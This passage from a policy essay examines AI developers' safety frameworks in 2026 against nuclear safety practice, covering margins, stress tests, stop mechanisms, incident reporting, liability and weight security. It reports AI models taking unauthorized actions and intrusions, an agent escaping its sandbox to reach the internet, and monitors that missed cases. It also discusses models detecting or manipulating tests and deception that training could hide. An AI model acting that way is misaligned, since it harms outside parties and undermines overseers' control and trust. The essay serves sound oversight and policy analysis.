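These were failed safeguards, but the failure required much less of the models than the one at OpenAI because there was no isolation to defeat. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the partner's environment had been closed off as intended. The behaviour was also of a known kind. Anthropic had reported milder cases before, and its August Risk Report includes a threat model for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

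The incidents arguably fell outside the threat models, because Anthropic's tests before release didn't anticipate them. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic also says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of such behaviour can be, which is good evidence that it had set the expected harm too low. But the damage did not require a stronger model, and a closed connection would have prevented it, so the missing isolation is the better explanation.

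The incidents show that Anthropic's case for low risk relies too heavily on models lacking strong covert capabilities. Even a model that isn't hiding anything can go unnoticed if no one is looking. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, yet the one from January went unnoticed for about seven months.

Checking for the behaviour would not always have revealed it either. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the records, its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

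In a recreation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how far the figures apply to real systems.

Closing the connection wouldn't prevent every such incident either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions after testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave it internet access. METR has begun an independent investigation of Anthropic's four cases. It has access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents, which is more than OpenAI gave its reviewers.

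### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In a prospectus for investors, the company first said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold, a judgement based on expected models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

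Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. They also show that this threshold works differently from the one for biological weapons. A laboratory can test whether a particular model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it cannot measure the pace of research by testing one model, because that pace depends on many models, the people using them and the available computing power.

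Companies have good reason to declare such a threshold early. If AI doubles the pace of progress and a company takes six months to confirm it, models will have made a year's progress at the old rate before the company responds. OpenAI's framework has a similar difficulty. One of its two signs of Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would equal 15 months at the 2024 rate. OpenAI recognises that this is a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI system that does research better than any human scientist.

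Anthropic's decision is therefore the clearest case in 2026 of a developer acting before a danger had appeared. It errs on the side of caution, but outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test result. A company preparing to sell shares also has mixed motives, because it must warn investors about serious risks but may also want to impress them with rapid progress.

### Failure, or the learning that frameworks allow for

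Both companies designed their frameworks to change with experience. Anthropic describes its approach as "iterative", and OpenAI says it constantly refines its practices. On this view, the events of 2026 were lessons to use in revising the frameworks. They did limited damage, and the companies published long accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI accepted delays and a large computing bill. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. A threshold first written in 2023, when no model was close to it, helped bring about that slowdown.

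The other reading is that the frameworks failed at their purpose, which is to have safeguards ready before a dangerous ability arrives. At OpenAI, the monitoring, the stronger sandboxes and the rules for Critical models all came afterwards. The company missed or misjudged warnings in May, June and early July. AI Lab Watch had called OpenAI's planned safeguards against misaligned models inadequate as early as April 2025. Learning from an accident is also a poor substitute for planning, because the next one could be irreversible.

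The evidence points to learning in some events and failure in others. Astra is the strongest example of learning, because a threshold prompted the response before anyone was known to have misused the model. The Hugging Face incident looks more like a failure, because a security alert did not expose it until six days after the intrusion ended and three days after the victim had gone public. Anthropic's intrusions are also closer to failure, since the company found them only when it searched old records, although it searched far more widely than it had to.

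The rules for reporting such events are also weak. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research prototype that carried out most of the breach. If so, what others can learn from a similar incident could depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

A lesson also has to be written into the rules to outlast the people who learned it. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their practices but not their public commitments. OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025, and Anthropic's from 8 July 2026, before it disclosed any of the intrusions. This isn't slow by nuclear standards, since the NRC took a year to issue its first orders after Fukushima, but reactors change little in a year. OpenAI went from its first High-rated cyber model to a Critical one in about seven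 months.

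## What AI frameworks could require for harms beyond the planned worst case

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards mostly against the kinds of event that had just happened. The FLEX rules require American nuclear operators to prepare for losing power and cooling, whatever the cause. An AI framework could include similar duties, which would have to work even when the developer's threat model was wrong. Six candidates already exist in part: margin, stress tests, protection by function, practical elimination, emergency response outside the company, and compensation.

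### Margin above the measured capability

A margin requirement would make a developer choose safeguards for a model somewhat more capable than its tests show. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had such a margin, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A new method that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

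The buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level had to be larger than the gap between tests. Suppose a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute falls just short of the warning level, the next test comes at 4 units, and the dangerous level is at 6. Even with this worst-case timing, the developer has a factor of 1.5 in effective compute left for anything the tests missed.

This works only if someone can predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary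 later.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy replaced the 6x buffer with a requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving finished models. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold. It still allowed some headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the months after testing, but called these effects very difficult to estimate. The policy kept the fourfold trigger for full testing and extended the time limit from three months to six.

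A buffer set as a fixed multiple of compute also gives less time as progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy includes an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a 6x buffer lasts about ten months (log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years). If the pace doubled, to 81-fold a year, the buffer would last about five months.

Developers now get some safety margin by applying safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic likewise applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed it. This approach starts safeguards earlier but doesn't make them stronger.

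A margin in the safeguards would be easier to check. For example, if attackers in the threat model give up after 10 hours, and a skilled team needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the margin is a factor of four. Outsiders could repeat the measurement after each release. The requirement would fail if a new model found jailbreaks in minutes, or if the developer gradually used up the margin by loosening its filters to please customers. TEPCO similarly gave up its natural margin at Fukushima when it dug down the bluff.

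### Stress tests for a wrong assessment or a lost safeguard

An AI developer could run its own version of Europe's nuclear stress tests by assuming that a model is one generation more capable than it had estimated, or that its main safeguard has stopped working. The developer would have to describe what happens next, how fast, and whether slightly worse conditions would lead to a much worse outcome.

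AI abilities can have cliff edges because many tasks are chains of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed. If a user with the model's help has a 70% chance of success at each step, the user completes the task about 3% of the time (0.7^10). This rises to 11% at 80% per step, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. A developer that tested only the 70% model would see little danger, although the next model might be at 90%. If the model can't help with one step and the chance of success there stays at 10%, no improvement in the other nine can raise the overall chance above 10%.

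Developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but when a new model is ready, they could test it against the safeguards they had approved for the previous one. The result would show how those safeguards would have performed if the developer had underestimated the previous model's capabilities by a generation. OpenAI did this by accident in July, when a prototype that was stronger than expected ran in a sandbox built for weaker models.

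Researchers have developed a method for the second assumption. In a 2023 study, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research assumed that a capable model was trying to sabotage the code it wrote. They instructed GPT-4 to play this role and measured how well a weaker, trusted model and a small amount of human checking could catch the sabotage. They did not count GPT-4's training to behave well as a safeguard. A developer could test other layers the same way, for instance by assuming that a model no longer refuses anything and measuring what the filters and account checks still stop.

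OpenAI's governance framework already requires staff to record foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A stress test would add the missing step of assuming that one of those conditions has come true and working out the consequences.

Two fixed assumptions won't cover everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. During limited use by staff, it failed in ways that no earlier test had revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

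A developer that sets its own stress test can choose assumptions it knows its safeguards will withstand. The European tests had no pass mark, so a bad result didn't by itself oblige anyone to act. An AI version would need at least to require the developer to fix any cliff edge or explain publicly why it won't. Attackers could use the full results to choose which layer of safeguards to target, so outside reviewers would have to read them in confidence.

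### Functions that work whatever the cause

A rule modelled on FLEX would require a developer to maintain the ability to detect trouble, stop the model, isolate the systems it can reach, and revoke its access or its users' access. Staff who discover that a model is doing something dangerous don't need to know why before they act.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, comes close to this approach. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet depend on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend). When employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. From then on, OpenAI has to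 rely more on the model's alignment, along with filters and monitoring, as 日本時事新聞 explains in its Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The stopping function, which OpenAI announced in *Control Room*, tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. The monitors send Control Room the identifier of a suspicious job. When that job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh.

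If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request from frontier research jobs. Many reactors use the same principle. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods drop and shut the reactor down.

Stopping a job quickly doesn't help much if deciding to stop it takes hours. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a configuration error and sent questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours, according to 日本時事新聞. If the alert had top priority, the pause came about two hours later than OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, which would have made almost no difference in this case. Its newer rule would have shortened the delay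 much more, because it requires an automatic pause whenever the monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

The September case also tested isolation. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it designed its new network controls so that a single compromise would not open a way to the internet, but in this case one error let a message out. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

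Automatic pauses can stop work over false alarms. Suppose that monitors check a million actions a day, wrongly flag one in 1,000, and that one action a day is a real escape. Staff would see about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. If every alarm stopped the work, researchers would soon demand a higher alarm threshold. If people reviewed every alarm, they would learn to dismiss them. OpenAI's AI investigators reduce the problem by checking doubtful cases before anyone gets a call. People alone couldn't keep up, since OpenAI has set as many as 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem.

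Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Programs it started on someone else's server keep running, and passwords it copied still work until their owner changes them. In July, a full response would have required Hugging Face's help as well as OpenAI shutting the model down. A framework should therefore limit the time from the first dangerous action to the last revoked password, and the developer should rehearse the full response.

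*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A legal power to order a company to stop a model would help if the company hesitated, but it would do nothing about a copy on a computer that the company doesn't control.

### Outcomes to practically eliminate

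For some outcomes, no response afterwards would be good enough. A framework could name these and require the developer to practically eliminate them, as reactor designers must do for the worst releases of radioactive material. One candidate is the theft of a model that can replace a rare weapons specialist. Another is irreversible sabotage by an AI system, which Anthropic notes would generally have to go unnoticed.

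Tests alone can't establish that an outcome is extremely unlikely. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer that wanted 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million would therefore need about 3 million attempts without a failure. The attempts would also have to resemble real attacks, in which the attacker learns from each failed attempt.

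An AI model, unlike a relief valve, may behave better when an inspector is watching. Anthropic's policy warns of a further problem once AI can automate research. AI systems might then be producing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, so reviewers would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls that an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

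Physical barriers offer better evidence for narrow claims. Nuclear plants use data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction, so that readings can leave a control system but commands can't get in. A developer that put a diode on the only connection to its stored weights, letting data in but not out, could make a strong case that nobody could steal them over the network. It would still have to guard against theft by employees and theft of disks, and a model in use has to send out answers, which such a diode would block.

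OpenAI's staff configure its systems so that research models have no live internet access, but a configuration can be wrong. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company didn't claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

Present evidence could thus support practical elimination of a few specific routes to harm, but not of an outcome as broad as a pandemic caused with a model's help. The requirement would do more harm than good if developers met it by multiplying small, guessed probabilities until the product looked negligible. It may be most useful when a developer can't show that a harm has been practically eliminated and has to decide whether to go ahead. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has delayed several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they didn't yet meet its safety standards, so a developer can sometimes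 accept a delay.

### Emergency response outside the company

Public authorities run the last layer of defence in depth, but they can't act until someone tells them about an emergency. An American nuclear operator has to be able to notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring one, and must notify the NRC within an hour. It also practises with the authorities in a full exercise every two years.

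The deadlines for AI developers are much longer. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines by type of harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

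| Event | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident | 2 days |
| Theft of model weights | 15 days, but only if it leads to death or injury | 5 days |
| Death | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 15 days |

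The theft row shows the most serious gap. Under SB 53, a California developer could learn that criminals have copied its most dangerous model without having to tell the state until somebody is hurt, by which time the best chance to prepare has passed. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might require some disclosure, but they aren't designed to warn public-health agencies. The simplest improvement would be to require developers to report the theft itself within a day.

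In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law has companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, because companies know the most about the technology. Public bodies then check what the companies say. The researchers urge California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, the state also sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards.

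A warning is useful only if the people who receive it can act on it. After a biological attack, they would need laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar pathogen, stocks of protective equipment, and factories that can make a vaccine quickly. For COVID-19, about 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully trialled vaccine. In 2021, the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days. These preparations also work against natural outbreaks, and they help whether the attacker used a jailbreak, a stolen model or no AI at all, so of all the protections against a mistaken threat model, they depend least on predicting the threat correctly.

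The equivalent for cyberattacks is software that is hard to break into and systems that recover quickly. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to set security requirements for developers, companies that host models and their customers, and to give defenders access to advanced AI. OpenAI thinks defenders have an advantage for now but may lose it. It also points to weak access controls and poorly funded maintenance, which have been problems for decades.

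These proposals are sensible, though they would shift part of the burden of dangerous models onto the public. A framework could require more of the developer itself, including naming the agencies it would call, agreeing beforehand on what it would tell them, and holding a joint exercise every year. Without exercises, the likely failure is mundane, such as an official receiving a technical report on a Friday evening and not knowing who should read it.

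### Compensation for losses no company can pay

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a nuclear accident and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. Each operator now buys $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide what to do about the rest. In a serious accident, victims don't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

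The shared layer gives every operator a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants. But because of the cap, the industry doesn't bear the full cost of the worst accidents. An accident as expensive as Fukushima, at about $200 billion, would cost about twelve times as much as the fund could pay. The scheme's only major test was Three Mile Island, where claims came to about $71 million and the first layer covered them.

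Cristian Trout argued in 2024 for a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of negligence, but only up to a limit, and they would have to carry insurance. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, opposed limits on liability in a paper the same year. He wants courts to hold developers strictly liable and to award punitive damages in smaller cases where a catastrophe could easily have happened. Developers would then, in effect, pay in advance for disasters that would bankrupt them.

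Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million a year. If near misses that lead to a lawsuit are 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, such a near miss happens every ten years on average. Punitive damages of $4.5 billion in each lawsuit would make up the missing $450 million a year. However, a court would need to know both probabilities to choose that sum, and it wouldn't know either of them.

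Weil's proposal addresses the incentive problem better because a liability cap removes the developer's reason to prevent anything worse than the capped loss. Trout's is more likely to get victims paid, since they can't collect from a bankrupt company. A legislature could combine the two by requiring insurance for ordinary losses without limiting liability above the insured amount.

Neither would compensate for the largest harms. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times the Price-Anderson fund. Only a handful of large developers would share the cost of an AI fund. Victims would also have to show that a particular model contributed to the harm, which may be impossible if the attacker ran a stolen copy that kept no records. Compensation should therefore come last among the six. It can make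 developers more careful, but it doesn't reduce the number of people hurt once an event has begun.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Most of these protections depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't apply filters, monitor use or close accounts. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already made copies.

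A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of its weights, so it goes wherever they go, but it isn't hard to remove. Later in 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, the successor model, for less than $200.

Developers therefore have to protect against this kind of harm in advance. They can start by making theft slow. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and their servers can send out only 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs at least 2.3 days to copy them. At 1 gigabyte a second, the thief needs only 33 minutes. Anthropic announced limits of this type in May 2025. Such limits give staff time to detect and stop a theft, provided that the thief can't carry the weights out on a disk. The company's current policy also includes "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

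Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, which is one of the few safeguards that someone who steals the model can't switch off. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered documents on hazardous biology out of the training data of fairly small models, with little effect on the models' other abilities. The models stayed weak in hazardous biology even after 10,000 further steps of training on relevant text, which suggests that a thief couldn't easily restore what was missing. But they could still use the information if someone included it in a prompt. A frontier model might also infer some of the missing knowledge, and filtering would make it less useful to medical researchers.

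A developer that plans to publish its model's weights faces the same problem by choice. It should assess the model without filters or monitoring, because neither will apply to anyone who downloads it. It could also offer the model as a monitored service for some months before publishing the weights, since it can withdraw a service if its assessment proves wrong.

### An invented developer and three extension conditions

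A hypothetical developer's framework has a threshold for biological misuse. The safeguards are a filter on requests and answers, account monitoring, and security for the weights. The design basis is a novice with an ordinary account. The framework also lists three design extension conditions that the developer must prepare for. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Condition | Functions left | Time to detect | Time to stop | What limits the harm |
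|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users widely bypass the safeguards | Account monitoring; closing accounts; withdrawing biology answers for all but vetted users | 2 days | 4 hours | A short period of exposure |
| Someone steals the weights | While copying continues: cutting the connection. Afterwards: none over the copy, only warnings to authorities | 6 hours if monitors notice the copying; 3 weeks if they don't | 10 minutes while copying continues; never afterwards | Slow transfers; knowledge left out of training; public-health preparedness |
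| The developer underestimated the model | All of them, but set for a weaker model | 90 days | 1 day | Margin in the filter; records that show who used the model for what |

Suppose that 200 people a year would try to misuse the model. A bypass that lasts 2 days and 4 hours would give about 1.2 of them unrestricted help. An underestimate that lasts 91 days would give it to about 50, or fewer if the filter still stops some of them. If a thief completes and publishes the copy, and it stays useful for five years, 1,000 people would get unrestricted help. The developer also has to consider how often each event happens.

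| Condition | Attempts with unrestricted help per event | Assumed frequency | Average attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards bypassed | 1.2 | Twice a year | 2.4 |
| Weights stolen | 1,000 | Once in 100 years | 10 |
| Capability underestimated | 50 | Once in 10 years | 5 |

Theft contributes the most, although it is by far the rarest. Halving its frequency would prevent five attempts a year, whereas detecting a bypass in one day instead of two would prevent about one. A developer that looked only at its incident record would probably spend its money on bypasses, because it would see two a year and might never see a theft.

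The ranking depends heavily on how long the stolen copy gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. If anyone could download an equally capable model after one year, the theft would account for only 200 attempts, or an average of two a year, and would drop to last place. The developer would then have good reason to prioritize faster detection and better capability tests. But the total danger would not fall, because from the second year attackers could use the downloadable model instead.

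## The argument for such requirements and the objections to it

The argument for making developers prepare for harms beyond their planned worst case has four premises:

1. Frontier safety frameworks match safeguards to a planned worst case.
2. In young fields, planned worst cases are often too low.
3. Much of the expected harm may come from events beyond the planned worst case.
4. Some measures reduce that harm without anyone having to predict its cause.

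The conclusion is that frameworks should require measures of this kind, such as the ability to stop a model quickly or to warn public authorities. A critic can accept all four premises and still oppose the requirements, because a measure could reduce harm but cost too much, give a careless rival an advantage, or tempt a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Frameworks that ask for an argument instead

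The first premise fits Anthropic's older policies better than its current one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Once AI can automate research, the argument has to cover every user, including teams backed by leading states. A developer that met this standard would have no stronger human attacker left to plan for.

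However, the standard is only a recommendation. Anthropic's minimum for weapons is still the ASL-3 protections, which it first chose with less capable attackers in mind. Williams and Freund also point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities and the new one does so only for the next level. The premise is therefore true of developers' commitments, but not of all their recommendations.

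### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

The second premise relies on engineering disasters, which are a biased sample. AI developers have also overestimated risks. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

Anthropic's use of ASL-3, which it applied as a precaution in May 2025, may be another example. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic adviser who led the policy's rewriting, reports that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial.

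Both decisions were about when a danger would arrive, not how bad the worst case could be. A company that adopts safeguards before it needs them bears the expense itself, but if it adopts them too late, it exposes other people to harm.

More recent evidence supports the premise. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed the references to cyber operations. It gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may no longer have expected such operations to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic later changed its view of how severe the consequences could be because of the intrusions by its own models. The damage was far from catastrophic, however, and the omission may still be justified as far as the worst outcomes are concerned.

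Anthropic has also been slow to notice changes in its own pace of research. Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus and found that the company warned in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, then added a week later that this had already happened. This evidence shows that AI developers can miss important changes even in their own work. That is enough reason to plan for a mistake, even though the evidence doesn't show how often developers set the worst case too low.

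### What safeguards leave behind

Nobody has the data to say what share of AI's expected harm lies beyond the planned worst case, but even a small share grows as the ordinary safeguards improve. Suppose that without safeguards, 90 units of expected harm come from events the developer planned for and 10 from events beyond them. If the safeguards reduce only the 90, the 10 become a larger share of the harm that remains.

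| Planned-for harm that safeguards prevent | Harm left within the plan | Harm beyond the plan | Share of remaining harm beyond the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |

This supports the third premise even without a heavy tail. But it assumes that the safeguards do nothing against larger events, which is too pessimistic for many safeguards. If they also prevented half of the harm beyond the planned worst case, the share in the third row would fall from 69% to 53%.

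The same table also supports an objection. The intrusions of 2026 were mostly failures of ordinary safeguards, so developers may be closer to the second row than to the third. Improving the ordinary safeguards from 50% to 75% would prevent 22.5 units of harm, more than twice as much as eliminating every event beyond the plan. This is consistent with the third premise, which is only that much of the harm may come from events beyond the plan. But a developer with a badly isolated test environment should fix the isolation first.

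### Differences between AI systems and reactors

The fourth premise borrows most from nuclear engineering, so it is the most vulnerable to doubts about comparing AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, arms races and treaties. The works on domestic safety rules, which are the closest to reactor regulation, are fairly new and more optimistic about what AI governance can borrow.

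Critics of the analogy say that software is harder to inspect than nuclear material, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that comparing even quite different technologies can supply concepts, show which policies fail and make bold proposals easier to discuss. The review's selection criteria favour this conclusion, because it included only works that used nuclear cases to make recommendations for AI, and people who thought the comparison was worthless would seldom have written one.

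Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that governments can't control AI as they controlled the bomb, because many companies build it and anyone can copy a published model. By their count, companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. These are strong objections to a plan to prevent the spread of AI, but they have little bearing on what a developer should do with a model on its own servers. Klyman and Piliero also want governments to consider requiring rigorous risk assessments before deployment, similar to those for dangerous research on pathogens.

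A comparison with reactors instead of bombs has other weaknesses. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor will give off an hour or a month after shutdown and size the emergency pumps accordingly, but nobody can calculate what the next AI model will do. This weakens the fourth premise, because an AI developer can't be sure that its emergency measures will be strong enough. It also strengthens the second premise. TEPCO's engineers understood their reactors but misjudged the tsunami risk, whereas AI developers can misjudge both the attackers and the system itself.

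A reactor also has only a few safety functions, and once it has shut down and cooled it is in a safe state. A general-purpose AI model has no complete list of possible harms, which is a reason to want protections that work without one. But the model may also have no safe state, since stopping it could injure patients if hospitals depend on it to check prescriptions. The developer would need a fallback, such as an older model, before it could safely promise to stop the newer one within seconds. This problem is much smaller for a model still in research.

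The most serious difference is that an AI system might work against its own safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer explains why this matters in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by MIRI, a research institute that opposes building superhuman AI under present conditions. Engineers distinguish evident failures, like a flat tyre, from hidden ones, like a flat spare that the driver discovers only when it's needed. If a developer trains a model until it stops failing tests for deception, the model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to deceive without getting caught, in which case the training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

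The engineer doubts that people could do much to limit the harm from a hostile system far more intelligent than they are. If so, the fourth premise is false for most measures against such a system, because a model that can defeat its monitors can probably also evade a stop command. The premise still holds for models that people can detect and stop, such as the agent that OpenAI's monitors caught in September 2026. A framework based on the premise therefore needs to specify the level of ability at which its emergency measures no longer count as protection.

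### Competition and the dropped commitment to pause

A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language and moved the strongest measures, including security at RAND's Level 4, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

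The first version of Anthropic's commitment, in 2023, already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors did less, whereas under the new policy it starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

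Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Karnofsky adds a practical difficulty. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the upper thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to act. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. If the company paused then, he thinks most people would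 conclude that it was raising a false alarm.

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the new policy. A promise to pause puts a company's reputation at stake, and they doubted that Anthropic would face as much outcry for going ahead after reporting unacceptable risk as it would for breaking such a promise. They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They became more positive after studying the details, because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and promised more information, including about models it uses only internally. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

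One of the less forgiving critics wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that a promise one can change at any time isn't a commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had never regarded a voluntary pause as a central aim.

The effect of a developer's restraint on total risk depends on how much business the developer loses to less careful rivals. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and the risk from each is proportional to its market share. If the careful one had the whole market, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1% a year, and if the careless one did, it would be 3%. The total risk is therefore 2% a year. The careful developer then adopts a measure that halves the risk from its own models. If it keeps all its customers, the total falls to 1.75%. If customers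 worth a tenth of the whole market move to its rival, the total returns to 2%.

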